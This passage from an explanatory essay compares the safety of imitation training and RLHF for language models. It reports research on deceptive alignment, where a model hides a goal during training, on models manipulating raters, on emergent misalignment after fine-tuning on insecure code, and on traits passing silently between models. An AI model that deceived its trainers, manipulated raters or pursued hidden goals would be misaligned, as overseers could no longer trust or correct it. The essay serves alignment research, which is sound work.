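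This differs from ordinary imitation, which does not train a model to exceed the people in its training data. A predictor could describe the work of a scientist it had never seen, or the results of a year-long project, but it still could not go beyond what some conceivable human might do.

Their safety argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues another goal but behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal. They expect this to be more likely when the intended goal is complicated, because training may then more easily produce a model with a simple long-term goal that works out what its trainers want. The goal "predict the next token" adds little complexity, since a good predictor already needs a detailed model of the world. "Satisfy human preferences" adds much more, because the model also has to represent those preferences.

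Suppose, with invented numbers, that training is half as likely to find a goal for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the simplest dangerous goal takes 15 bits and prediction takes 20, training favors the dangerous goal by $2^5$, or 32 to 1. If human preferences take 100 bits, it favors the dangerous goal by $2^{85}$ to 1. Other features of training can outweigh a factor of 32 much more easily than one of $2^{85}$. Training on prediction also rewards the model one token at a time and gives it little reason to learn about its own situation, both of which make long-term deception less likely.

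Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge serious gaps. A model that predicts people has to represent their long-term planning, and further training could lead it to use that ability for goals of its own. The model might also predict the output of a dangerous AI instead of a careful scientist. Asking for a better report could make this more likely if the model comes to treat most research reports as AI-written.

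RLHF may leave a language model a predictor and only condition it on getting a high reward. "Conditioning Predictive Models" calls this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and considers it plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, the developer can't tell which condition the model has learned, because text from a helpful AI and text from an AI pretending to be helpful could earn the same reward.

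Christiano doubts that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation when both models are equally useful. The condition matters because people might make up for a less useful model by using a larger one or giving the model more freedom. He suspects the differences are small, but is unsure. He agrees that a model trained on ratings may try to manipulate its raters. But he thinks it would be far more dangerous to get better work from a predictor by telling it that a future superhuman AI wrote the text.

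Other participants added that selecting for useful answers may have much the same effect with any algorithm. If a developer labels a model's best answers "GOOD" and then asks for more text with that label, the model may learn to imitate the same goal-directed character that RLHF would have reinforced. Text-davinci-002, a well-known example of a model becoming oddly repetitive, had only had supervised training, although critics had blamed RLHF for the repetition.

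Experiments from 2025 show that imitation can also make a model harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced similar behavior with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers.

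Alex Cloud and colleagues found a less visible risk in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies also passed from one model to the other, but the effect did not occur when the two came from different base models. This matters because developers now often use models to write training examples. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning a model on its own output loses some of the safety they expect from ordinary prediction.

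*RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, compared models trained on new tasks by imitation learning and by reinforcement learning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning usually preserved more of the model's old abilities, because it moved the model less far from its starting point on that task. This is some evidence against the view that imitation stays closer to the pretrained predictor. But the study measured abilities such as answering general knowledge questions, not honesty or willingness to cause harm.

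The 2026 Alice and Bob experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues fits the conditioning hypothesis in a simple case and shows the danger of not knowing which condition a reward selects. It can't show whether a longer run on harder tasks would produce an agent with goals of its own.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by training some copies of a pretrained model on demonstrations and others by reinforcement learning, until both kinds completed the same share of realistic tasks. They could then count how often each kind lied, hid mistakes or sabotaged work in situations that neither had trained on. If the imitation copies behaved clearly better, and the difference grew with larger models, Christiano's doubt would be hard to maintain. If both kinds behaved about equally badly, developers would have little safety reason to give up reinforcement learning.
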